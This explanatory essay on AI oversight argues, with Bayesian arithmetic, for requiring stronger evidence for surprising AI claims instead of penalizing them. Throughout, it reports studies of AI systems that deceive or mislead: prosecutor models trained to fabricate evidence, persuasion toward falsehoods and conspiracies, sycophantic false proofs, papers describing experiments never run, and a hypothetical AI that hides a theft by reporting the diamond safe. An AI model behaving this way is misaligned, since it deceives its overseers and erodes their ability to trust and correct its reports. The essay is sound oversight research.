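# Requiring stronger evidence for surprising AI claims instead of penalizing them

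## What does it mean to ask more evidence of a surprising AI claim?

Requiring more evidence for surprising claims is one possible rule for supervising AI systems that have information their overseers lack. Developers train such systems partly through reward. A person, a panel or another AI model scores the system's output, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The overseer is whoever decides whether to accept a claim and what reward it earns. People who only use a finished system are overseers in a weaker sense, because they decide which of its conclusions to act on.

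This works fairly well while the overseer can tell good answers from bad ones. It becomes difficult when the system reports something the overseer finds improbable. An honest, well-informed system will sometimes do that because the overseer was wrong about the world. A manipulative system will do it because it benefits if the overseer believes something false, and a system that has only learned which reports win approval may do it with no further aim. Any of these systems can support the improbable conclusion with a fluent, detailed and apparently careful argument.

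Suppose an AI research assistant reports that a cheap drug, approved years ago for another condition, slows a disease. The assistant has gone through thousands of papers and patient records, and it offers a mechanism, a statistical analysis and references. Before reading the report, the overseer would have given this drug a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, having watched many such candidates fail. If the overseer ignores the report and it is true, patients lose years of health. Accepting a false report wastes a clinical trial and, where acceptance feeds back into training, rewards the assistant for a falsehood.

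The overseer could give the assistant a smaller reward for surprising claims, or give the usual reward but only once the evidence is strong enough to overcome the initial doubt. Comparing these two approaches requires some basic probability.

### Counting surprise and evidence

The overseer's 1 in 1,000 is a prior, the probability they give a claim before considering the evidence offered for it. Surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the prior, measured in bits. A claim with a prior of one half has 1 bit of surprise, and each further halving adds another bit. The drug claim has about 10 bits, so it is about as surprising as ten heads in a row from a fair coin.

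A check is any procedure whose result bears on a claim, such as an experiment, a replication or a program that verifies proofs. Its power is the probability that a true claim passes, and its false-accept rate is the probability that a false claim passes. Power divided by the false-accept rate is the likelihood ratio of a pass, which is how many times more probable a pass is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains that doctors use the same ratio to interpret a screening test, dividing the true positive rate by the false positive rate.

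Bayes' rule then says how far the result should move the overseer. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the drug claim starts at 1 to 999. Suppose the overseer has a separate team repeat the analysis on patient records from another country, and this check has a power of 80% and a false-accept rate of 5%. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the odds to 16 to 999, a probability of about 1.6%. The probability is still low because false claims far outnumber true ones at the start. Among 100,000 claims this improbable, 100 are true and 99,900 are false, and the check passes 80 of the true ones and 4,995 of the false ones.

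If the claim had started at even odds, passing the same check would have raised its odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. The check is equally good in both cases, but improbable claims are false far more often to begin with.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which Arbital's online explainer *Bayes' rule* recommends for getting a feel for the strength of evidence. A likelihood ratio of 2 is worth 1 bit, and a ratio of 16 is worth 4. The drug claim has 10 bits of surprise, so the passed check, worth about 4 bits, leaves it about 6 bits short of even odds. How far past even odds the overseer should insist on going depends on how bad a mistake would be.

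Ten bits is less evidence than it may sound. The essay *strong evidence is common* points out that people encounter very large likelihood ratios every day. Someone who says "I can juggle" gives strong evidence that they can, presumably because few people who can't juggle would say so. A large likelihood ratio comes mainly from a low false-accept rate. Raising the replication's power from 80% to 100% would increase its likelihood ratio only from 16 to 20, while cutting its false-accept rate from 5% to 0.5% would increase it to 160.

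The assistant's report is itself testimony, so it has its own likelihood ratio. That ratio depends mainly on how often the assistant would produce a report this good about a drug that does nothing.

### What a convincing argument is worth

An overseer might check a surprising claim by reading the argument, questioning the assistant, and accepting the claim if persuaded. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran experiments that allow a rough estimate of how well this check works. In the first, 123 students answered two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer. On the last question, the model always argued against the student's original choice. It persuaded the student 76% of the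 time when arguing for the truth and 82% of the time when arguing for a falsehood.

If those figures are treated as power and false-accept rate, they give a likelihood ratio of 0.93. The gap between them is within the range of chance, so the ratio is best read as near 1, meaning that knowing a student was convinced gave almost no information about whether the model was right. On their first question, students were convinced more often when the model was right (81%) than when it was wrong (61%), but that difference was also within the range of chance. Even taken at face value, it would make a student's being convinced worth less than half a bit of evidence that the model was right.

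The student started out unsure about the last question, so the model's answer was not very surprising. But across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found an advantage for truth when people began very confident in their own position. Being convinced may therefore be a somewhat better guide when the AI contradicts a firm belief, though nothing in the results suggests that it provides 10 bits of evidence.

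Experience with the adviser helped participants only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation, which overseers of advanced systems will often be unable to do. With that feedback, participants came to follow a reliably helpful model 67% of the time and a reliably wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, the reliably wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

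Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found a similar symmetry in conversations about conspiracy theories. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argue for it or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against it, although automated fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracies as slightly stronger. Truth did have some advantage in producing large changes in belief, since 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

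In a later study in the same series, Costello and colleagues found more encouraging results for regulating evidence. When they told a standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise in conspiracy belief shrank to about 4.6 points, while the fall produced by debunking stayed near 11. The restriction separated true conclusions from false ones much better than listeners had on their own. However, it was an instruction that the model mostly followed. An overseer who suspects manipulation cannot count on compliance and has to verify the evidence some other way.

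Training can make the problem worse. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, arguing from a fixed list of evidence to another model acting as juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. With a skeptical juror whose probability started at 0.1, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models. Invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication appeared in nearly every trial with the skeptical juror, compared with 73% of trials with a neutral one.

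A juror whose belief rises from 0.1 to 0.96 has moved from odds of 1:9 to 24:1. Only evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 216 would justify that change, but these jurors made it in response to arguments full of fabrications. Their initial doubt did not protect them, because a low prior protects an overseer only if the overseer can also judge how strong the evidence is. Honest methods such as appeals to logic were also associated with larger shifts in belief, so the reward gave the prosecutors no reason to prefer honest methods over fabrication.

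Judges can also fail by appearing to check a claim without testing it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined cases in which weaker AI models, judging the work of stronger ones, accepted wrong answers. On programming problems, shortcuts accounted for 92% to 100% of these errors in two of the three model pairings, and the usual shortcut was to restate the stronger model's claim as if that verified it. A judge can restate a false claim as easily as a true one, so a restatement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no bits of evidence, however many times the judge repeats it.

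### The two rules side by side

Under a surprise penalty, the overseer subtracts an amount that grows with surprise. In the simplest version,

reward = base reward − (price per bit × surprise).

Under the escalation rule, the overseer fixes a level of confidence and accepts a claim once the evidence brings it there:

accept when prior odds × likelihood ratio ≥ required odds.

An accepted claim earns the full base reward, however surprising it was at first. Claims of equal importance must reach the same odds to be accepted. A claim with a lower prior needs stronger evidence to reach those odds. This follows from Bayes' rule and requires no special suspicion of novelty.

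This example uses a base reward of 1, a penalty of 0.05 per bit, and required odds of 9 to 1 (90% confidence). The check is the replication described above, which has a likelihood ratio of 16.

| Claim and evidence | Reward under the surprise penalty | Result under the escalation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Even-odds claim, one passed check | 0.95 | Accepted at 94%, reward 1 |
| Drug claim, one passed check | 0.50 | Not yet accepted, at 1.6% |
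| Drug claim, evidence of 9,000 to 1 | 0.50 | Accepted at 90%, reward 1 |

The drug claim gets the same 0.50 under the penalty whether its support is thin or overwhelming, because the penalty depends only on the prior, which is set before the evidence is considered. This is the basis of the main objection to penalties, which concerns their effect on a system that is often right about surprising things. Under the escalation rule, the claim in the middle row is still pending. The overseer has not called it false, and the assistant can still improve its position by bringing better evidence.

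A surprise penalty also differs from a penalty on dishonest methods. Wei and colleagues tested a penalty on dishonest methods by deducting reward when a prosecutor used tactics such as fabrication. They got their best results when they combined the deduction with guidance on acceptable tactics and a few honest demonstrations. An overseer could add such a deduction to either rule, since it depends on how the system argued, not on how improbable its conclusion was.

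### From Hume to Sagan

Hume argued for the principle behind the escalation rule in *Of Miracles* (1748). He wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence" and that testimony loses force as the event it describes becomes more unusual. He would believe a reported miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. In terms of odds, which Hume did not use, this means believing the report only when the posterior odds favor it. For the drug, the overseer would weigh the 1-in-1,000 chance that it works against the chance that the assistant is mistaken or deceptive.

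Hume's essay also includes a case similar to that of an overseer who knows less than the AI system. An Indian prince who had never seen water freeze refused to believe the first accounts of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned justly, even though the accounts were true, and said that it took very strong testimony to convince him. Good enough witnesses could have met that standard.

Hume was wary of the audience as well as the witnesses. He observed that surprise and wonder are pleasant feelings that incline people to believe stories they ought to suspect. Similarly, participants in the conspiracy experiments said that the model arguing for the conspiracy had told them more that they had not heard before.

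Others had stated the principle earlier. *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (O'Toole, 2021) lists Benjamin Bayly as a forerunner. In 1708, he asked for "a very extraordinary proof" of very extraordinary matters. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi published a version with the word "proof" in 1975. A posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, quotes Truzzi tracing the idea to Hume and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It also cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's use of the now familiar wording in the *Washington Post* of December 16, 1977. Sagan repeated it in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*.

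Sagan never defined "extraordinary," and Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, complains that critics have used the slogan to dismiss research that was merely new. On Deming's reading of Hume, a claim is extraordinary only when a massive body of evidence directly contradicts it, and extraordinary evidence is just a very large amount of ordinary evidence. The drug claim would not qualify, since no such body of evidence shows that this drug fails. A rule based on priors would still require more evidence, because most candidates like it fail. Measuring surprise in bits removes some of the vagueness, but Deming also argues that unexpectedness depends on the observer, and an overseer's prior can be disputed for the same reason.

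The version for AI has no standard name. It combines the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, checks from science and software engineering, and enforcement through reward-based training. Researchers have studied these parts separately, but no published experiment appears to have trained a system under the whole rule, so any conclusion about how it would perform is inferred from related work. Training also introduces a difficulty that the prince did not face with the travelers who told him about frost. An AI system in training makes claims to its overseer many thousands of times, and the reward for each accepted claim changes what it will claim next.

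## What is lost if surprising claims are simply penalized?

An AI system in training makes claims over and over, so a charge on surprising claims teaches it to stop making them. With the price per bit written as λ (lambda), the surprise penalty is:

reward = judged value − λ × surprise

Judged value is how much the overseer would value the answer on its merits. Suppose an accepted answer is worth 1, a rejected answer or silence is worth 0, and the penalty per bit of surprise, λ, is 0.2, four times its value in the earlier comparison. The claim that the cheap drug works has about 10 bits of surprise, so the deduction is about 2. Even if the overseer were fully convinced, the assistant would score about −1, which is less than the 0 it would get for silence.

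The opposite report, that the drug does nothing, has a prior of 999 in 1,000 and about 0.0014 bits of surprise, so its deduction is only 0.0003 points. If the overseer accepts the report, the assistant earns almost the full 1 point, and an overseer who already thought the drug useless has little reason to look further. So when the drug works, the assistant earns about 2 points more by reporting that it doesn't.

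Lowering λ helps only partly. At λ = 0.2, the assistant scores higher by staying silent than by making any claim with more than 5 bits of surprise (a prior below 1 in 32). At 0.05, that limit rises to 20 bits (a prior of about one in a million), and the true drug report scores 0.5. But the expected falsehood still scores more than 0.5 unless the overseer catches it at least half the time. In general, a proven truth scores higher than the expected falsehood only when the chance of catching the falsehood is greater than λ times the truth's surprise. That chance is probably small for something everyone already believes, because few people spend money checking it.

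### A low prior is already a deduction

The escalation rule also makes things harder for improbable claims, so it may look like the same penalty under another name. Writing Bayes' rule in logarithms shows why it isn't:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + bits of evidence

The drug claim starts at about −10 bits, which is fair because most claims like it are false. But strong evidence can make up for that low start. A result with a likelihood ratio of 9,000 adds about 13 bits and brings the claim to a little over +3 bits, or a probability of 90%. The claim is then as probable as one that started at even odds and gained 3 bits, so its low start no longer counts against it.

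A surprise penalty is a mistake if it still applies after the overseer has weighed the evidence. An overseer who reaches 90% confidence in a claim by Bayes' rule has already accounted for its low prior, so subtracting λ × surprise counts that prior twice. If the judged value cannot exceed 1, no amount of evidence can offset a deduction of 2.

Letting evidence offset the penalty solves this only if evidence is weighted heavily enough. Suppose the overseer adds 0.1 for each bit of evidence and deducts 0.2 for each bit of surprise. The drug claim then needs 20 bits of evidence to break even instead of 10, a likelihood ratio of about a million instead of a thousand. If the overseer weighted both equally, the reward for an improbable claim would follow its posterior log-odds. That would no longer be a penalty in the objectionable sense, and it would be close to the escalation rule.

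An overseer who penalized surprising claims would have marked down two recent, well-supported results in mathematics, even after verifying them. *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes how an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had proposed 80 years earlier. Erdős thought a certain arrangement of points was essentially the best possible, and the model found a better one. According to the essay, some people suspect that mathematicians had looked in the wrong direction because of his authority. The second result, a slightly faster way to multiply very large integers, was among hundreds more that OpenAI released in October 2026. A summary that the blogger thezvi quotes in *New Math from OpenAI* calls it probably the most shocking of these and says very few people would have predicted it.

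### How a system learns to repeat the overseer's beliefs

A system can learn to say what its overseer expects even without an explicit penalty. Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a language model trained to answer questions about superstitions. When the question is what happens if you break a mirror, the trainer marks "seven years of bad luck" as wrong and a sensible answer as right, then adds many more examples. Both "tell the truth" and "say what the questioner thinks is true" fit these labels. If the trainer mislabels even one answer and the system has the correct information, only the second rule fits every label. If the trainer makes no mistakes, both rules fit equally well, so training on the labels doesn't favor the truthful one.

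Alexander was discussing a report by the Alignment Research Center, a research group that studies how to get AI systems to report what they know. The report distinguishes a "direct translator," which reports honestly, from a "human simulator," which works out what a person would believe and reports that. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond and a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, because anyone watching the camera would think so.

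This argument is about which rules fit the training data, not which rule a real system would learn. But a surprise penalty would favor the human simulator. Whenever the truth would surprise the overseer, the penalty lowers the direct translator's score and not the simulator's, even if the overseer later discovers the truth and labels both answers correctly. The penalty therefore has much the same effect as mislabeling an answer every time the truth is surprising.

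It would also undermine one of the remedies that the center considered. A skilled operator stages thefts that fool the observers, then grades the system's reports by where the diamond really is. The system earns a reward for reporting the theft but not for repeating what observers believe. The center doubted that this would be enough, because a simulator might learn to anticipate any trick a human operator could devise. But the remedy can work only if correct reports earn a good reward even when observers find them incredible. A report that the diamond has gone, made while the diamond is plainly visible on camera, might have 10 or more bits of surprise. At a λ of 0.2, the penalty would cancel the reward for that report.

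### Evidence from sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people and the models trained on their preferences often favored well-written sycophantic answers. Later studies have measured sycophancy in more detail, but none trained a system under a surprise penalty, so they are indirect evidence about what happens when a system has an incentive to give the expected answer.

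Some of the clearest results come from mathematics, where the correct answer is not in doubt. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 504 competition problems so that each asked for a proof of something false but plausible. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medalist checked the alterations. OpenAI's GPT-5 offered a "proof" 29% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 70%. Lack of ability was part of the trouble. On the problems that called for full proofs, GPT-5 accepted the false statement in 48% of cases where it could not solve the original problem, but also in 21.5% of cases where it could.

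Newer models have improved, but unevenly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) includes a similar test built from 87 statements in recent research papers. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a false proof 72% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-5.4 and 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

A sycophantic system often still has the correct answer available. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of attention heads (components that move information between words) carried the user's stated opinion into the model's choice of answer. Disabling those heads greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. An overseer who rewards expected answers may therefore lose information that the system already has.

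How much pushback moves a model depends on the kind of pushback and on how sure the model is. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations about 760,000 times with eleven leading models, with and without a line of pushback. When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently on a moral question, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than it did without pushback. When the user only mildly questioned the answer, the increase was about 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, mild questioning had the larger effect, at 22 points compared with 13 for the fairly confident opinion. Claude Opus 5 did not move in response to the fairly confident opinion. Across ten of the models, the effect of that opinion was about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers were divided than on questions where they all agreed.

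This last result partly supports penalties. When a system is unsure, deferring to a well-informed overseer can be reasonable, and a small penalty might mainly affect claims the system is unsure about. However, models also gave way on questions they had always answered consistently. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), users' false counter-claims turned 13% to 27.5% of judgments from correct to incorrect, depending on the model.

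Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can make AI models more sycophantic. Developers often train a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new answers in their place. The researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, and collected 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. The researchers then had another model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others.

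Their analysis makes it possible to estimate what a surprise penalty would add. If a user is 90% sure of a wrong answer, agreeing has about 0.15 bits of surprise and correcting the user has about 3.3. With λ at 0.2, the penalty would lower the reward for the correction by 0.63 more than the reward for agreement. If the reward model had scored the correction higher by less than that, agreement would now earn the higher reward, and further optimization would tend to make the system more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues instead propose a deduction for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common.

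Getting the rewards right may not be enough, because much of the sycophancy arises before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three small open models through their training and tested them on three sycophancy benchmarks. After learning from example conversations, but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This fits reasonably well with Shapira and colleagues' account, which predicts decreases as well as increases. A developer who avoids surprise penalties should therefore not expect that alone to produce a candid system.

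Even when a system says nothing false, its users can miss the right answer and become more confident. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people try to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers had to be even. After each guess, GPT-5.1 gave a new example. With the model in its default mode, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the model gave random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points.

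People who guessed "increases by two" learned little from 8-10-12, although it was a valid example. They needed an example they didn't expect, and a surprise penalty would have discouraged giving them one. But surprise alone does not explain the difference, since only 14.1% of people found the rule when shown examples that deliberately contradicted their guesses. The random examples had the advantage of not depending on the guess.

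People's preferences add to the problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In its experiments with 2,405 people, one sycophantic interaction made participants less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, users still preferred the sycophantic models. These results concern approval of conduct, so they are weaker evidence about factual claims, but they suggest that users won't reliably push back against a system that tells them what they expect to hear.

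### The penalty developers already use

Developers already apply a penalty that looks like a surprise penalty. When they train a language model on a reward model's scores, they usually also charge it for moving away from a reference model, which is often a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The charge is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate for each token, meaning a word or piece of a word:

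charge = β × (log probability under the trained model − log probability under the reference model)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook explains that a system trained on the reward score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the penalty keeps the system's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Both are good reasons for caution about unusual outputs, because a reward model's scores are less reliable for text unlike its training data.

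The KL penalty also resembles a low prior in one important way. From the solution that Shapira and colleagues give, it follows that a fully trained system would choose between two outputs, A and B, with these odds:

trained odds = reference odds × e^((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model supplying the prior odds and the reward taking the place of evidence. If A starts at 1 to 999 and β is 0.1, A becomes the more likely output once its reward is about 0.69 higher. A high enough reward can therefore offset the penalty, but it does so equally for a true answer and for a false one that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. If the reference model gives an output zero probability, no reward can raise it, just as no evidence can raise a prior of zero.

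This calculation uses the probabilities of strings of words. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the aim as staying close to the original model's style, which can have little to do with how probable a claim is.

Suppose the assistant is completing the sentence "In this analysis, the drug ___ the disease." A reference model trained on many published abstracts might give "slowed" a probability of one half, since abstracts often report successes. If the trained assistant always writes "slowed," the penalty for that word is about 0.7β. The calculation doesn't use the overseer's 1-in-1,000 prior. If the assistant then gets into the habit of calling the drug "the agent under consideration," a phrase the reference model would use one time in a thousand, the penalty for that phrase is about 6.9β, although the claim hasn't changed.

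The KL penalty for each word also depends on the text before it. After several paragraphs of favorable statistics, "the drug works" is a likely conclusion and gets little penalty, whether the statistics are real or invented. The penalty also applies to unusual wording along the way, but an assistant can fabricate evidence in ordinary prose. The widespread use of KL penalties is therefore not evidence that penalizing surprising claims works, nor does it show that current systems already apply a full surprise penalty.

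### The case for penalties

The most obvious advantage of a surprise penalty is that the overseer doesn't have to run a trial, hire a replication team or wait for a result. Once the prior has been estimated, applying the penalty takes almost no work. But the estimate has to stay accurate when the assistant is trained against it. Shapira and colleagues warn that a system trained against an imperfect detector of agreement may learn to exploit its errors, and a measure of surprise would face the same problem. The assistant could also reduce its penalty by being vague. "The drug may help some patients" is less surprising than "the drug slows the disease," but it is also less useful. Counting only the savings on checking also ignores the harm to patients when a treatment is missed.

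A penalty can also be applied to claims that can't be checked, and the case for it is stronger there. An overseer who can't test an improbable claim should usually keep doubting it. But they can do that without a penalty, by not accepting the claim and giving it no reward. The penalty makes a difference mainly when the overseer is liable to be talked into accepting the claim.

In Jones and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.5 succeeded 82% of the time with falsehoods and 76% with truths. If a similar system received a reward of 1 for each success, a penalty of more than 0.82 per claim would discourage both the falsehoods and the truths, while a penalty of 0.8 would discourage only the truths. The exact figures would differ for the drug claim, which was much more surprising than the claims in the experiment. But a penalty based only on surprise cannot separate true claims from equally surprising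 false ones.

Penalizing surprising claims may lose little if nearly all of them are false, and there is some evidence that they are. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. In the organizers' own tests, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review.

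More recently, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had nine advanced AI systems write 135 papers on open scientific problems. Inc. Russia reports that about 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the system had not done. That many failures is hard to dismiss, even though one of the systems, GPT-6 Astra, acted as judge and also received the best marks, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

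By contrast, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts in its October release, by thezvi's count, and none of the three had a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. OpenAI chose what to publish, so this is weak evidence about the system's unpublished attempts. But it suggests that the share of surprising claims that are true can vary enormously with the system and with how the claims were checked. An overseer can use that share to set the prior, and adding a penalty for the same reason would then count it twice.

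The Carnegie Mellon failures also show a limit of deterrence, since an invented experiment with an unsurprising result would receive almost no surprise penalty. A manipulative system doesn't always need surprising falsehoods either. If it has let a thief take the diamond, its most useful lie is that the diamond is safe, which the overseer already believes. If anything, a surprise penalty makes this lie more attractive, because the system would be penalized for reporting the theft.

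A similar problem comes up when developers try to train models not to be sycophantic. *Euston* (2026) describes a model trained to recognize corrupted mathematical statements. If the test contains only false statements, a model that always answers "false" gets a perfect score. The developers therefore trained the model on matched pairs of true and false statements and tested it on a balanced set, where always answering "false" does no better than chance. A developer who tried a surprise penalty would likewise need surprising truths in the training and test data, because without them a system that always repeated the overseer's expectations would score very well.

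One argument for penalties is harder to answer. If failed claims carry no penalty, a system can submit thousands of bad ones and hope that some get through. A refundable penalty would discourage this without punishing true claims that are proven. Suppose the assistant puts down 2 points with the drug claim and gets them back, plus a reward of 1, if the claim passes a check that true claims pass 90% of the time and false ones pass once in 10,000. A true claim then gains 0.7 points on average, and a false one loses about 2. Without the refund, the true claim would lose 1.1 on average. With the refund, the assistant gains on average by making any claim that has more than a two-in-three chance of passing. Where no check exists, the claim can't earn the refund, and the overseer has to decide whether to penalize it or leave it open.

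## Which improbable claims need extra evidence, and how much?

To use the escalation rule, an overseer has to decide which claims need extra evidence and how much to ask for. Surprise alone is not a good enough guide, because people rightly accept some extremely surprising claims when an ordinary newspaper reports them. An 18th-century reply to Hume helps explain why this is reasonable.

### The lottery objection

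Suppose a newspaper that is right 99% of the time reports that ticket 61,304 has won a lottery with 100,000 tickets. The claim has a prior of 1 in 100,000, or nearly 17 bits of surprise, far more than the drug claim, yet a reader can be 99% confident in it. If another ticket had won, the paper would have printed 61,304 only if it made a mistake, which it does 1% of the time, and happened to print that number out of the 99,999 wrong ones. The chance of both is about 1 in 10 million. The report therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 9.9 million, enough to turn odds of 1 to 99,999 into odds of 99 to 1.

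Now suppose that the clerk who supplies the results holds ticket 61,304, and that every error in the paper comes from the clerk submitting that number. The paper is still right 99% of the time, but if the ticket lost, the chance that the paper prints its number is now 1%. The likelihood ratio falls to 99, and the reader should be only about 0.1% confident that the ticket won. If the clerk caused just one error in ten, the reader should still be only about 1% confident. Confidence falls because the source is now more likely to make this particular claim when it is false, even though the prior and the paper's accuracy are the same as before.

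Richard Price, the minister who arranged the publication of Bayes's essay on probability, used lotteries to argue against Hume in 1767. Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) reprints the argument. Price took Hume to mean that people should reject a report whenever the event was less probable beforehand than a mistake by the witness. By that standard, they would have to disbelieve every lottery result. Price gave the example of a newspaper that was right only two times in three about uncommon events. A reader who rejected nine such reports would be wrong about six of them.

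The lottery example doesn't count against the odds form of Hume's principle, which compares the chance that the reported ticket won with the chance of a false report naming that ticket. The false report is about a hundred times less likely. Scholars dispute whether Hume deserves this more generous reading. Earman thinks Hume's essay fails badly, while Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, calls Earman's treatment of it "abusive and merciless."

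Price also saw when people are right to be suspicious. He wrote that they would believe at once that number 1500 came first out of the wheel but hesitate over number 1, although both are equally probable. Number 1 makes a better story, so someone is more likely to have invented it. Similarly, people who had bet on a number would believe a stranger who reported that number without knowing about the bet, but doubt one who knew, even if that stranger hadn't bet on it. An AI assistant is often like the stranger who knew, because it can usually work out which result would impress the overseer.

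Price went too far when he argued that if witnesses are honest and make mistakes at a fixed rate, the improbability of what they report makes no difference. Earman shows that this fails for an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones. If a witness who mistakes the color one time in ten says that the ball drawn was white, the probability that this is true is only 1 in 112, because every misperceived black ball produces the same false report. In the lottery, errors are spread over thousands of numbers, so any one number is rarely reported by mistake.

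The drug claim can take either form. If an overseer asks an assistant that errs one time in ten whether a particular drug works, and it says "yes", the claim is still only about 0.9% likely to be true, as with the urn. If the overseer instead knows that exactly one of 1,000 drugs works and asks which one, the assistant's answer has a 90% chance of being right, provided its mistakes are spread evenly over the other 999. Both answers have about 10 bits of surprise and come from equally accurate assistants, but the first needs much more supporting evidence.

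An overseer should therefore use a claim's prior to work out how much total evidence it needs, then subtract the evidence the report provides. A report from a disinterested source whose errors are scattered may provide all the evidence needed. If training has rewarded the assistant for impressive discoveries, its report may provide almost none.

McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, similarly argues that a witness does not lose credibility by making a claim that is improbable only because it is specific, like a lottery number. Other improbable claims can lower the witness's credibility, but the testimony may still make those claims considerably more probable. Agreement between independent witnesses can restore some of the lost credibility.

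An earlier paper by McGrew, *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, considers a man who tells one tall story after another about unrelated events. Each story supports only its own event, but all of them support the hypothesis that he is a liar. Suppose an honest assistant would report a new cure in 1 task out of 100, and a fabricating assistant in 1 out of 2. If three tasks produce three unrelated cures, the odds that the assistant is fabricating rise by a factor of 125,000. An exceptionally capable honest assistant could also report three cures in a row, so the overseer would have to check some of them to tell which kind of assistant it has.

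### What makes a claim extraordinary?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more general account in Arbital's *Extraordinary claims*. He considers a claim extraordinary if it contains complexity or precise detail that nothing yet supports, or if it contradicts a deep generalization about how the world works. He doesn't consider a claim extraordinary just because it has important consequences, is unpopular, or can be believed for bad reasons.

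One of his examples is a stranger who offers to rent out an apartment in New York for $2,000 a month. Plenty of people own apartments in New York, so the claim of ownership is ordinary, but the stranger may be running a scam. The motive to lie makes the stranger's word weaker evidence without making the claim less probable beforehand. Someone buying a house in San Francisco might also pay a third party to check the title, because even a small doubt is worth removing when millions of dollars are at stake.

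A motive to deceive lowers the likelihood ratio of an AI's testimony, and high stakes raise the confidence the overseer should require. If the overseer also lowered the prior for either reason, they would count that reason twice.

When generalizations conflict, Arbital gives priority to the deeper one. Before anyone had looked at the temperature record, people could have inferred from how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light that adding it warms the atmosphere. That claim might have conflicted with the observation that summers in some country had never averaged above 30°C, but this is a shallower regularity, which carbon dioxide can affect. An overseer who knows only the local record might therefore find the claim surprising when someone who knows the physics would not.

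These criteria identify extremely improbable claims better than they set priors in general. Like Deming's definition, they would probably class the drug claim as ordinary, even though its prior is low. An overseer can learn that prior only by counting how often similar drugs fail.

A detailed claim does not always need extra evidence. A winning lottery number is very precise, yet a newspaper report is enough to establish it. Detail makes the true story less probable beforehand, but it can also make that exact false story less probable. If the two effects cancel, the overseer needs to estimate how often reports of this kind are true. The effects do not cancel when the source has a reason to choose those details, as the clerk did.

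### Calculating the required evidence

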